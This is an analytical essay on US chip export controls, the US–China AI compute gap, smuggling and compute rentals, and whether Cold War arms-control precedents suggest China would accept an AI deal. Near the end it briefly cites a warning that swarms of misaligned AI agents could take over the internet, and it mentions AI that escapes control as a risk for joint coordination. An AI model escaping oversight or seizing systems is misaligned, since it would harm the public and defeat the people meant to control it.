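The evidence includes mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more for 2026. They also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

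Mismatched records alone do not prove smuggling. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was first sent, so an ordinary, legal server that passes through Malaysia produces the same mismatch. Nanos and colleagues rely on price to tell smuggled servers from ordinary ones. The servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

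Renting compute was legal until the November 2026 rule, and large Chinese companies did it openly. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August, American officials were mapping these rentals, prompted by the Chinese model Kimi K3. IFP estimated in October that rented compute would grow from 1 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

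The November rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, as Nanos and colleagues describe. But rentals are only part of China's supply. If the rule eliminated them all, IFP's forecast of that supply for 2027 would fall from 8.8 million to 6 million, widening the gap from 6:1 to about 9:1. To double the gap, Washington would also have to stop most smuggling and licensed sales.

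### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group modelled two American policies. Under the transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American compute, but only through the largest American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the administration and Congress shut down remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. For each policy, Rhodium considered a weak and a strong expansion of China's own chip production. The last column of the table converts Rhodium's ratios into the compute China would have for every 100 units in the United States.

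| US policy | China's chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | China's compute per 100 US units, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak | 7x | 5x | 20 |
| Transactional | Strong | 7x | 3x | 33 |
| Strict enforcement | Weak | 12x | 17x | 6 |
| Strict enforcement | Strong | 12x | 5x | 20 |

American policy and Chinese chip production matter about equally in 2030. In the last column, switching from strict to transactional policy gives China 13 or 14 units of compute, about as much as a successful expansion of its chip industry would. Rhodium instead concludes that under strict enforcement, China's own production becomes the dominant variable by 2030. Production does look dominant in the ratios, because 17 is so much larger than 5. In 2027, before new factories can contribute much, policy accounts for nearly all of the difference.

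The strong-production cases look optimistic for China. For the gap in all installed chips to fall from 12x to 5x, China would have to add more than one unit of compute for every five the United States adds, ignoring the retirement of old chips. Epoch's optimistic case puts Huawei at 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia in 2030, and it assumes Nvidia makes no progress for two years. Other Chinese designers would add to the Chinese total, and Google and Amazon to the American one. A gap of 5x under strict enforcement is possible, but Chinese chipmaking would have to do much better over the decade than Epoch expects.

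Rhodium doubts that either policy will be carried out consistently, because it expects Washington to be pulled between fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influences on the White House. American decisions have changed the gap substantially before. In October 2025, IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it allowed no exports and no chips were smuggled. Selling China the B30A, a less powerful version of Nvidia's then-current flagship, would have cut that to less than 4 times. Trump declined to sell the B30A but approved the H200. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in one year than it could make annually until 2028 or 2029.

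### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese hardware

Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. IFP estimates the lag at 6.5 months and McGuire at eight, while *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that it may reach nine.

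Some analysts see almost no gap in model performance. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, an earlier Rhodium report, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate the two sides' models as at parity but call the United States and its allies dominant in chips and cloud computing. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record-low 6 percent in July, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. A few percent on a benchmark can take months to make up, so a gap this small is compatible with Epoch's figure. Predictions of Chinese parity have also been premature before. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, but by Epoch's index it didn't.

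Chinese models lag American ones by much less than a rough calculation based on compute would predict. According to McGuire, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If a country's models depended only on its compute, a country with a sixth of the leader's compute would be about 15 months behind, the time the leader's compute took to grow sixfold. IFP puts the American advantage in training compute at 16 to 1, which would mean a lag of about 23 months, more than three times the actual lag.

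Smuggling and renting narrow the usable compute gap from 50 to 1 to either 6 to 1 or 16 to 1. They cannot fully explain why Chinese labs are only six or seven months behind, because IFP already counts smuggled and rented compute in its Chinese total. For the lag to be that short with a gap of 16 to 1, Chinese labs must be getting more out of each chip or getting something from American labs.

According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, chip restrictions and tighter access to finance pushed Chinese developers to concentrate on efficient models. The developers have also relaxed some accuracy requirements to gain speed and save money. Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply compute but cannot replace it, and that the side with more chips will find more of these algorithms. That side may not be able to keep them to itself, however, since a method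 that one lab discovers at great expense may be cheap for others to copy.

Chinese labs also use distillation, which means training a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. They send American models huge numbers of questions and train on the answers, so they don't have to build as much training data themselves. American companies forbid this, and Anthropic says that Chinese labs get round the ban with thousands of fraudulent accounts. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, an accusation Beijing rejects. Analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say that distillation is not the only explanation for the companies' progress. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because its models are among those being copied, but IFP also considers distillation a key factor.

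McGuire gives no calculation for the claim that tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. At the growth rate above, doubling the compute gap from 6x to 12x would add about six months. That would extend an eight-month lead to 14 months, the longest lag Epoch has recorded since 2023. Even Rhodium's widest gap, 17x in 2030, would add only about nine months. To reach two years, the United States would probably also have to stop most distillation, or AI would have to speed up AI research so much that a lead in chips begins to compound, as Anthropic expects.

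### Can hardware controls hold?

Sceptics doubt that the United States can enforce the controls well enough to maintain the compute gap. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that officials can't track chips at scale, that foreign suppliers step in when allies are less strict, and that buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and intermediaries. It also cites DeepSeek as evidence that Chinese labs can adapt to a shortage.

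Another objection is that, even with perfect enforcement, a large compute gap may not worry Beijing much if it cares mostly about industrial AI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, distinguishes two ways AI improves. In one, labs use large numbers of chips to train frontier models, and export controls can slow this. In the other, factories use AI and collect data from machines and production lines, which developers use to improve the next models. China has an enormous manufacturing base for this, and open models reduce the compute a factory needs.

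McGuire answers the complaint about enforcement by calling the loopholes "a policy choice that can be changed". BIS's record on remote access supports his view, since it closed much of that loophole with a single regulation once it decided to act. Rhodium also recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November, after the matter had become public.

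Smuggling is harder to end through a policy decision. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Better-funded enforcement would catch more such schemes, but BIS would still depend on cooperation from governments in Southeast Asia. Export rules will not take away efficient algorithms, which are not a loophole in the controls.

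If the leaks in the export controls are policy choices, Washington can choose to reopen them. It permitted H200 sales less than a year before it restricted rentals. Beijing therefore has a reason to wait for a more permissive US government, even if a determined one could make the gap much larger.

### How long the leverage could last

A large compute gap gives Washington leverage only to the extent that Washington can change it. In Rhodium's scenarios for 2030, moving from strict enforcement to the transactional policy would raise China's compute from 6 to 20 units per 100 if its own chip production stays weak, more than tripling it. If production is strong, the same move would raise China's compute from 20 to 33, an increase of about two-thirds. China would still benefit from relief in that case, but could do without it much more easily.

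Money may also limit the value of relief. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the Chinese shortage partly to a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend little mainly because they are not allowed to buy the chips. If he is right, they would invest much more after relief. But if they also lack capital, as Brookings suggests, some of the gap would remain whatever Washington offered.

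The form of relief also matters, because Washington can cut off rented compute but not chips already sold. The transactional policy would therefore narrow the gap while leaving Washington able to widen it again, but that would also give Beijing a reason to avoid relying on rented compute.

Epoch's production estimates suggest that the United States will have substantial leverage from offering or withholding chips until at least 2028, unless it lets China have them before then. Until then, American policy determines the size of the compute gap. After that, the gap depends increasingly on whether China can make enough high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 30,000 wafers of this memory a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. If CXMT reaches that volume early, or other Chinese memory makers add to it, the leverage could fade around 2029. If SMIC's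 processor production then becomes the limit, as Epoch expects, the leverage could last into the 2030s.

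## Widening the lead until China prefers a deal

McGuire argues that Beijing will refuse limits on its AI as long as it believes it can catch up with the United States, so Washington should tighten the controls until Beijing gives up that belief, and then negotiate. This is the most developed case for the second premise, that a large compute gap would make China prefer a deal to continuing the race. It draws heavily on the history of arms control, which supports some of the argument.

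### Maximum pressure

In May 2026, shortly before Trump met Xi in Beijing, McGuire set out three ways to change China's incentives. Washington could loosen the controls, as Beijing has asked, and let China catch up. It could keep its current policy and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Or it could close every loophole in the controls and widen the American lead as far as possible, which McGuire calls "maximum pressure".

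McGuire rejects loosening the controls because the United States would then have to rely on China's goodwill, both to keep to an agreement and to refrain from turning its stronger AI against American interests. He also objects to waiting, which he considers a gamble on a disaster terrible enough to change Beijing's mind. But he takes the Cuban missile crisis seriously as a precedent. American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing of substance before the crisis, he writes, and within a year of it the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have never had a comparable fright. An essay from the Hoover Institution also compares today's AI races with the late 1950s and early 1960s, and finds little sign of an arms control agreement between the two powers.

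Maximum pressure is supposed to make China want a deal because it would fear American models once it was 18 or 24 months behind. McGuire concedes that China would have little leverage in talks at that point. He expects it to comply anyway, because American models would by then be good enough to help Washington catch and punish any cheating. But if the United States broke the deal, China might not notice and could do little about it, so Beijing would have to choose between continuing a race it was losing and trusting a rival it could not hold to account.

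McGuire's list omits at least two options. One is to trade relief from the controls for restraint, which he rules out because he thinks Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. The other is to slow down first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Washington would work to slow China down only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless. McGuire would apply that pressure before the talks, and no American government has tried either approach.

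### What Anthropic and its chief executive claim

Anthropic wants the same tightening as McGuire but says less about how this would influence Beijing. In the favourable scenario in its *2028* paper, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China gets the equivalent of a 2028 American model only in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic says this delay gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI, and that the United States gains "significant leverage" to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

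The paper explains the breathing room in some detail but barely explains the leverage. Anthropic doesn't say what Washington would ask for or what China would get in return. It recommends closing the loopholes, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI, none of which involves negotiating with Beijing. The engagement on safety that the paper discusses is mostly dialogue with Chinese AI experts. Anthropic's earlier case for the controls was simply to deny China the technology. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

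Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes closer to making China an offer. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking tools among its members and denies them to adversaries, so that staying outside becomes less and less attractive. Countries with different politics could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally every country eventually would. This is coercion in form, since the pressure ends when the target complies. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so to join, the Chinese Communist Party would have to change how it governs China as well as how China develops AI. It would probably find limits on training runs much easier to accept.

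Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out a plan in three steps, which don't have to come strictly in order. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

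This is an argument for having time to slow down, which doesn't require China to agree to anything. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical response, highlights Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Amodei had reasoned the same way in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, suggesting that six months of a two-year lead be spent on safety.

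Amodei does not offer to trade the controls either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the last step as seeking coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. McGuire would also keep the controls whatever happened in the talks. But McGuire's plan makes China's agreement the goal, whereas Amodei's first two steps would still gain some time if Beijing refused to coordinate.

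Analysts disagree about how much time a lead can provide. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is about nine times China's AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, extra compute means more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so Parrack thinks a slowdown might reduce the overall speed of US progress only a little, or not at all. If so, the United States could slow down without persuading Beijing first. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary. On that view, it matters a great deal whether the lead could also get China to negotiate.

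### The Cold War treaties

In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September, McGuire argues that states have signed strategic arms treaties only when the two sides were already at overall parity or when one had concluded that it could not win and should accept a disadvantage. He finds no case in which a treaty between unequal states made the leader give up its overall advantage or restrained a follower that still hoped to win. An agreement on AI development today would therefore be unprecedented, because the American lead is clear but not dominant and China still believes it can get ahead.

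| Agreement | Main terms | Balance between the two sides, according to McGuire |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) and Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Identical limits on nuclear tests | Both had already tested extensively |
| SALT I (1972) | Froze deployed missiles at current levels | More Soviet missiles, but an American edge in warheads per missile |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Identical caps on missile defences | Better American technology, more Soviet deployment |
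| SALT II (1979), START (1991) and New START (2010) | Identical caps on long-range nuclear delivery vehicles | Parity |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | Heavily favoured the United States |

According to McGuire, all but one of these agreements came at parity, which is a problem for a policy of widening the gap. Someone who cared only about getting a treaty could conclude from the same list that Washington should let China catch up. McGuire doesn't deny that parity produces agreements, but he wants an agreement that also preserves the American lead, which leaves the INF Treaty as the main precedent. One reason to share that aim is the danger of a neck-and-neck race, which Anthropic describes.

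At the time of the missile crisis, the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. The two countries agreed to the hotline and the first test ban while that lead lasted, so the 1963 treaty is hard to attribute to parity. But the Soviet government accepted no limits on its missiles. It built them as fast as it could for the rest of the decade and signed SALT I once it had caught up. During those years, a large American lead coincided with modest agreements but no ambitious ones, which is roughly the situation with China today. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards an AI incident hotline with Beijing, while both countries continued to develop AI at full speed.

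SALT I also shows the risk of exempting the leader's best technology from a deal. American negotiators left multiple warheads out of the agreement because the United States was ahead in them. The Soviet Union then developed its own and put them on its larger missiles, and by the late 1970s many American officials feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based missiles. An AI treaty that capped chips but not algorithms might preserve the American advantage for a similarly short time.

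The United States was ahead in missile defence when it agreed to limit the technology in the ABM Treaty. McGuire explains that American officials did not expect missile defence to give them a lasting edge, because the Soviet Union could overwhelm any system with cheap extra missiles. Washington might accept limits on AI for a similar reason if it decided that a more capable model would bring no lasting security, perhaps because nobody could reliably control it. It could come to that view without China falling any further behind.

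The analogy to arms control has limits, whichever treaty one prefers. The National Institute for Public Policy points out that arms control never developed mechanisms for resources such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. Missiles also had few civilian uses, so a government could give them up without giving up economic growth.

### Why Gorbachev signed

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, in which the Americans had a large advantage. According to McGuire, Mikhail Gorbachev signed because he had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the arms race, particularly as American progress in missile defence and precision weapons was weakening the Soviet position.

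The economic part of this explanation has good support. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that Soviet decline relative to the West was the main reason for Moscow's retreat from the Cold War. The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s, and the military took a far larger share of it than in the United States. But Soviet leaders before Gorbachev had faced much the same problem and made no large concessions. Archie Brown, a historian of Soviet politics, emphasises Gorbachev's own ideas and argues that no other plausible leader in 1985 would have followed the same course. On that account, American pressure may have helped, but it could work only on a leader who already wanted to end the competition.

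The timing of the treaty does not fit the pressure explanation very well either, because the treaty became possible when the Soviet government worried less about the American technological lead. When NATO began to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe in late 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered sweeping cuts if Reagan would confine his missile defence programme to the laboratory. Reagan refused and the summit failed. In February 1987, Gorbachev dropped that condition for intermediate-range missiles, although Reagan had conceded nothing on missile defence. Soviet scientists, including the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, had been arguing that the programme was less of a threat than it seemed because cheap countermeasures could defeat it.

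NATO's missiles gave Gorbachev a reason to sign the INF Treaty, because they could reach Soviet territory within minutes and the treaty removed them. When NATO announced in December 1979 that it would deploy the missiles, it also offered to negotiate limits on them. Two years later, Reagan proposed to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped its own missiles of that type. The treaty, McGuire's best example, is therefore a strong precedent for pressure that comes with an offer to remove it. McGuire proposes to keep export controls out of the talks, so his plan lacks such an offer, which is arguably why the pressure on Moscow worked.

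Another difference is that the Soviet Union had more of the missiles the treaty covered, so it had to destroy more for both countries to reach zero. If the United States and China cut their AI compute to an equal level, the United States would have to give up far more than China.

### Monopoly, battleships and the bargain of 1968

The Soviet–American treaties are a small sample from one rivalry. Three other episodes test whether a weaker state will accept limits because it is behind.

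In June 1946, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries ban and destroy the weapons before setting up controls. The negotiations stalled that year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

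The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not produce an agreement with the Soviet Union, though a larger lead is hard to imagine. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and spies were supplying his scientists with American designs. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its programme while the Americans, at first, kept their bombs. McGuire can fairly reply that the plan's failure fits his rule, since Soviet leaders had not concluded that the race was lost. But the episode also suggests that a very large lead does not by itself convince a rival that it has lost. A government with the scientists to build the technology may see its rival's success as proof that it can catch up.

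The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is better evidence for McGuire. Japan, already behind, signed an unequal treaty because the alternative was to fall further behind. It accepted a limit of three tons of battleships and other capital ships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed that Japan could not win a shipbuilding race with the much richer United States, and the navy was already taking around a third of the national budget.

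But the United States had to make concessions to get the agreement. Its delegation opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 ships, half of them still under construction, giving up a fleet that could have dominated the Pacific. It also agreed not to strengthen its bases in Guam and the Philippines, which left the smaller Japanese navy fairly secure in its own waters. The American negotiators knew how hard they could push because codebreakers were reading Japan's instructions to its delegates and had learned that Tokyo would settle for the lower ratio. An American negotiator today could not count on knowing so precisely what Beijing would accept.

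Japanese officers who had opposed the unequal ratio gained influence during the 1920s and early 1930s, and they treated it as a humiliation imposed by the Western powers. In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later. An AI agreement that restrained both sides for fourteen years would be a considerable success. But a country that signs because it is behind may go on resenting the terms, and it can leave when its government or its prospects change.

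The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is even more unequal. It recognises five countries as nuclear powers and bars all other members from ever acquiring nuclear weapons. Many countries joined without having lost an arms race, including West Germany, Japan and Sweden, which could all have built nuclear weapons. They accepted unequal terms in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology, a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament and, above all, some confidence that their neighbours would not build weapons either. West Germany and Japan also had American protection, which the United States could hardly extend to China.

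Sharing technology was thus part of the bargain. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a formal model of technology races named after the UN's nuclear agency, examines when a leader does better to share some of its discoveries than to withhold them. A follower that already enjoys part of the benefit has less reason to join a dangerous race. In the model, sharing can work even when neither side can verify the other's compliance, and in some conditions where paying the follower to stay out would not. The size of the gap between leader and follower is critical. This result is theoretical, but it makes McGuire's choice between giving in and maximum pressure look too narrow.

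In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, with McGuire as the guest, the host suggests that the NPT could become a model for AI negotiations within two or three years. If so, it matters which role China would play. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT together when they were close to parity, and its main purpose was to bind everyone else. A similar AI treaty would have Washington and Beijing jointly keep the most dangerous AI from others, but it would do little to slow either of them.

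China's own nuclear record includes both defiance and restraint. After the Soviet Union withdrew its promise of a sample bomb in 1959, China built one alone despite being very poor, and tested it in 1964. It condemned the 1963 test ban as an attempt by the nuclear powers to preserve their monopoly, and stayed out of the NPT until 1992. Yet China kept a small arsenal for decades and did not try to match the superpowers. It could tolerate being far behind because a few surviving missiles were enough to deter an attack. Beijing might likewise accept second place in AI if some level of capability made it safe from a stronger rival, but it is not clear that AI offers any such level.

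### Would China race harder?

A country that expects permanent inferiority may take more risks. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a situation in which states keep racing even when the chance of catastrophe is high, because certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty look worse. McGuire wants to convince Beijing that it is losing, and he says both governments regard leadership in AI as existential. A government that believed it was losing an existential race could sign a treaty, but it could also put everything it had into one last attempt to catch up.

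China could also try to hold back the United States. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report on what could follow. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AI that matches human abilities in all areas, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became durable. This is again Fearon's problem of shifting power, with the United States as the rising state.

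McGuire and Anthropic have a partial answer. China already smuggles chips and copies American models, so a smaller lead would not end theft. Anthropic also expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. That may be true once the advantage exists, but the danger Bauschard describes comes earlier, while the lead is growing and China can still do something about it. Export controls are only one possible cause of that danger, though. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly in American laboratories, Beijing could conclude that it is running out of time to act even if Washington had sold it every chip it wanted.

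How hard China resists would also depend on the terms of the deal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. Like McGuire, Salib favours pressure, but wants Washington to use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal, whereas McGuire's approach leads to an agreement that locks in the American lead. The Japanese case suggests that a country that is behind may accept such an agreement for a while, and China's nuclear history suggests that it may tolerate a gap if it feels secure. Neither gives much reason to expect China to accept a gap that keeps growing.

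In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) question whether either side has to lose first, arguing that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is already the rational choice for each state. If they are right, the two governments still have to recognize this and trust each other, and maximum pressure would do little to help. But McGuire thinks both governments actually rank leadership above safety. If they do, showing that they would be better off with different priorities won't produce a treaty.

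### The Soviet example as seen from Beijing

McGuire hopes that China will do what he thinks Gorbachev did, but Chinese strategists have studied the same events and drawn the opposite lesson. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now heads the AI Policy Network, describes reminding a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

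One remark from an unnamed person is weak evidence, but McGuire reports the same attitude among senior military thinkers. Leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also say that Soviet concessions in arms talks weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. Xi has treated the Soviet collapse as a warning. In a leaked 2012 speech, he blamed it on wavering ideals and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist. He was talking about the Communist Party's hold on power rather than arms control, but a Chinese official who proposed following Gorbachev's example would still have a hard time.

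Beijing's strategists think that conceding from weakness ruined the Soviet Union, which is a serious problem for a plan that has the INF Treaty as its main precedent. McGuire presents this view as a reason Beijing will not negotiate sincerely today. It is at least as much a reason Beijing might not concede after falling further behind.

Another possible lesson of the Soviet story is that the arms race itself did the damage. A Chinese leader who believed that Moscow had bankrupted itself trying to match American weapons would have some reason to accept limits before the cost became unbearable. But the lesson applies less well to AI, because Soviet missiles never paid for themselves and Beijing expects AI to make the economy grow.

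Beall still came home believing that pressure works. He says every Chinese adviser, laboratory director and strategist he met brought up American policy. They complained about export controls, limits on remote access and the blacklisting of companies, in that order, and then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall concludes that the Biden administration's talks in 2024 failed because it lacked leverage, and that Washington now has it. He wants to tighten the controls further while coordinating with China on two narrow dangers, AI used as a weapon and AI that escapes control.

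The timing complicates this conclusion, because the main chip controls were already 19 months old when the 2024 talks took place, so their existence alone cannot explain the change. Beall says the stakes became real with Anthropic's limited release in April 2026 of Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system. If Mythos explains the new interest in managed risk, Chinese officials were responding to what American AI could do, and the chip shortage mattered mainly because it kept them from having a similar model. That fits McGuire's idea that fear of American models would lead China to negotiate. It also suggests that a frightening demonstration can have some effect even when China is only months behind. But the officials asked for a conversation about risk, and Beall reports no offer to slow down.

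### Whether there is time

AI may become dangerous before the lead is large enough to do what McGuire wants. China's lag can grow by at most one month per month, even if its progress stops completely. If China made no progress from December 2026, its eight-month lag would reach 18 months in October 2027 and 24 months in April 2028. If it kept advancing at half the American pace, the lag would reach 18 months in August 2028 and 24 months in August 2029. Even the slower schedule assumes a much stronger effect than export controls have had in their first four years.

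In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. If he is right, the danger could arrive before China had fallen 18 months behind, even under the most extreme assumption. The United States would also have spent that time developing AI as fast as it could, because slowing down would shrink the lead that was supposed to persuade China to make a deal.

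McGuire could reply that the length of the lag matters less than how much AI improves during it. If AI begins to speed up its own development, an eight-month lag in 2027 might mean a larger difference in ability than a two-year lag does today, and China's leaders could lose hope of catching up much earlier than the number of months suggests. That is possible, and it would make the plan work faster. But Beijing would then become willing to talk just when the technology was moving fastest and an agreement was most urgent.

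The negotiations would take time too. SALT I took two and a half years, and the INF Treaty took six, including the Soviet walkout. The Washington Conference agreed on limits for five navies in only 12 weeks, but those limits covered battleships, which nobody could hide.

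## Trading relief from controls for restraint, and whether the promise would be believed

NATO's missiles helped produce the INF Treaty partly because NATO offered to remove them. The nearest equivalent for AI would be an American offer to loosen the chip controls if China slowed down. McGuire and Amodei both want to keep the controls whatever happens in the talks, but a few other writers see them as something to trade. That would work only if Washington were willing to make the trade and Beijing believed that the relief would last.

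### Throttling in exchange for pacing

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed the most direct version in October 2026, shortly after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower AI development. They predict that China will never sign a deal to slow down that makes it permanently second. So they argue that a workable deal must slow both countries and leave neither permanently behind. Since China might still prefer to race, Washington must be prepared to restrict its supply of compute if it refuses, and to give up those restrictions if it agrees. This is coercion in the strict sense, because Washington threatens China with the same restrictions that it offers to give up as a reward.

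Goldstein and Salib had relied much less on threats a year and a half earlier. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they wanted Washington to respond to Chinese progress by collaborating. A month later, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), they proposed merging a leading lab from each country and giving the merged lab the largest stock of compute in the world. Each government would get its own version of the lab's models and roughly half the compute for running them.

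They chose a joint lab because they thought disarmament would fail. Countries that give up missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but if they gave up frontier AI they would also lose the science, medicine and growth it would have brought. A promise to share models would fail too, since either side could secretly build a better one. If the joint lab stayed ahead of every other lab, neither government would have to trust the other's promises. They also thought second place might be intolerable, because the loser of the race could be annihilated in a war.

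The older essay raises a problem for the newer proposal. Two countries that stop at the same level of capability are still unequal if one can run many more copies of its models. With six times China's compute, American companies could run about six AI workers for every Chinese one under the same capability limit. Splitting compute equally would solve this, but it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to close the whole gap. If a pacing deal left the gap unchanged, Beijing might see it as something close to permanent second place.

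Washington has also already carried out much of what it could threaten. It could still withdraw the H200 licences or press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing chipmaking tools in China. But in November it cut off much of China's access to rented compute without asking for anything in return.

The Effective Altruism Forum contributor alesziegler tentatively expects either a continuing race, perhaps with a few rules, or a single ceiling for both countries, since neither would accept a subordinate position. Beijing's response to Amodei's pacing plan, which would keep the chip controls, fits that prediction. China's commerce ministry rejected the plan, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). So Beijing objects to pacing without relief from the controls, at least when an American company proposes it. No American government has offered pacing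 with relief, so it is unknown whether Beijing would accept that.

### Mallaby's change of mind

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in a *Washington Post* essay in January 2023. He thought they might keep frontier AI out of China's hands and give the United States a large lead. By May 2026 he thought they had failed, telling The Wire China in an interview that Chinese labs were only about six months behind.

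A book tour had also changed Mallaby's view of what China might agree to. Friends who had worked on the controls under Biden had told him that people in China did not care about AI safety. But in about 30 conversations about AI during eight days in four Chinese cities, people kept raising safety unprompted. His Chinese translator warned him not to read too much into this, because the Communist Party had little interest in anything except acceleration. Mallaby accepts that his evidence is thin. It casts doubt on the claim that nobody in China wants to talk, but it is weak evidence of what Xi would sign.

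Mallaby would offer to loosen or remove the controls, if necessary, in exchange for a joint non-proliferation agreement, rather than drop them unilaterally. The agreement would mainly aim to stop criminals and terrorists from using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for cyberattacks or eventually to make biological weapons. Both governments would review models before release, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would stop developers from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. Mallaby expects other countries to go along because none has a complete AI industry of its own. He would rely mainly on deterrence to manage the rivalry between the two powers, perhaps with some limits on the arms race.

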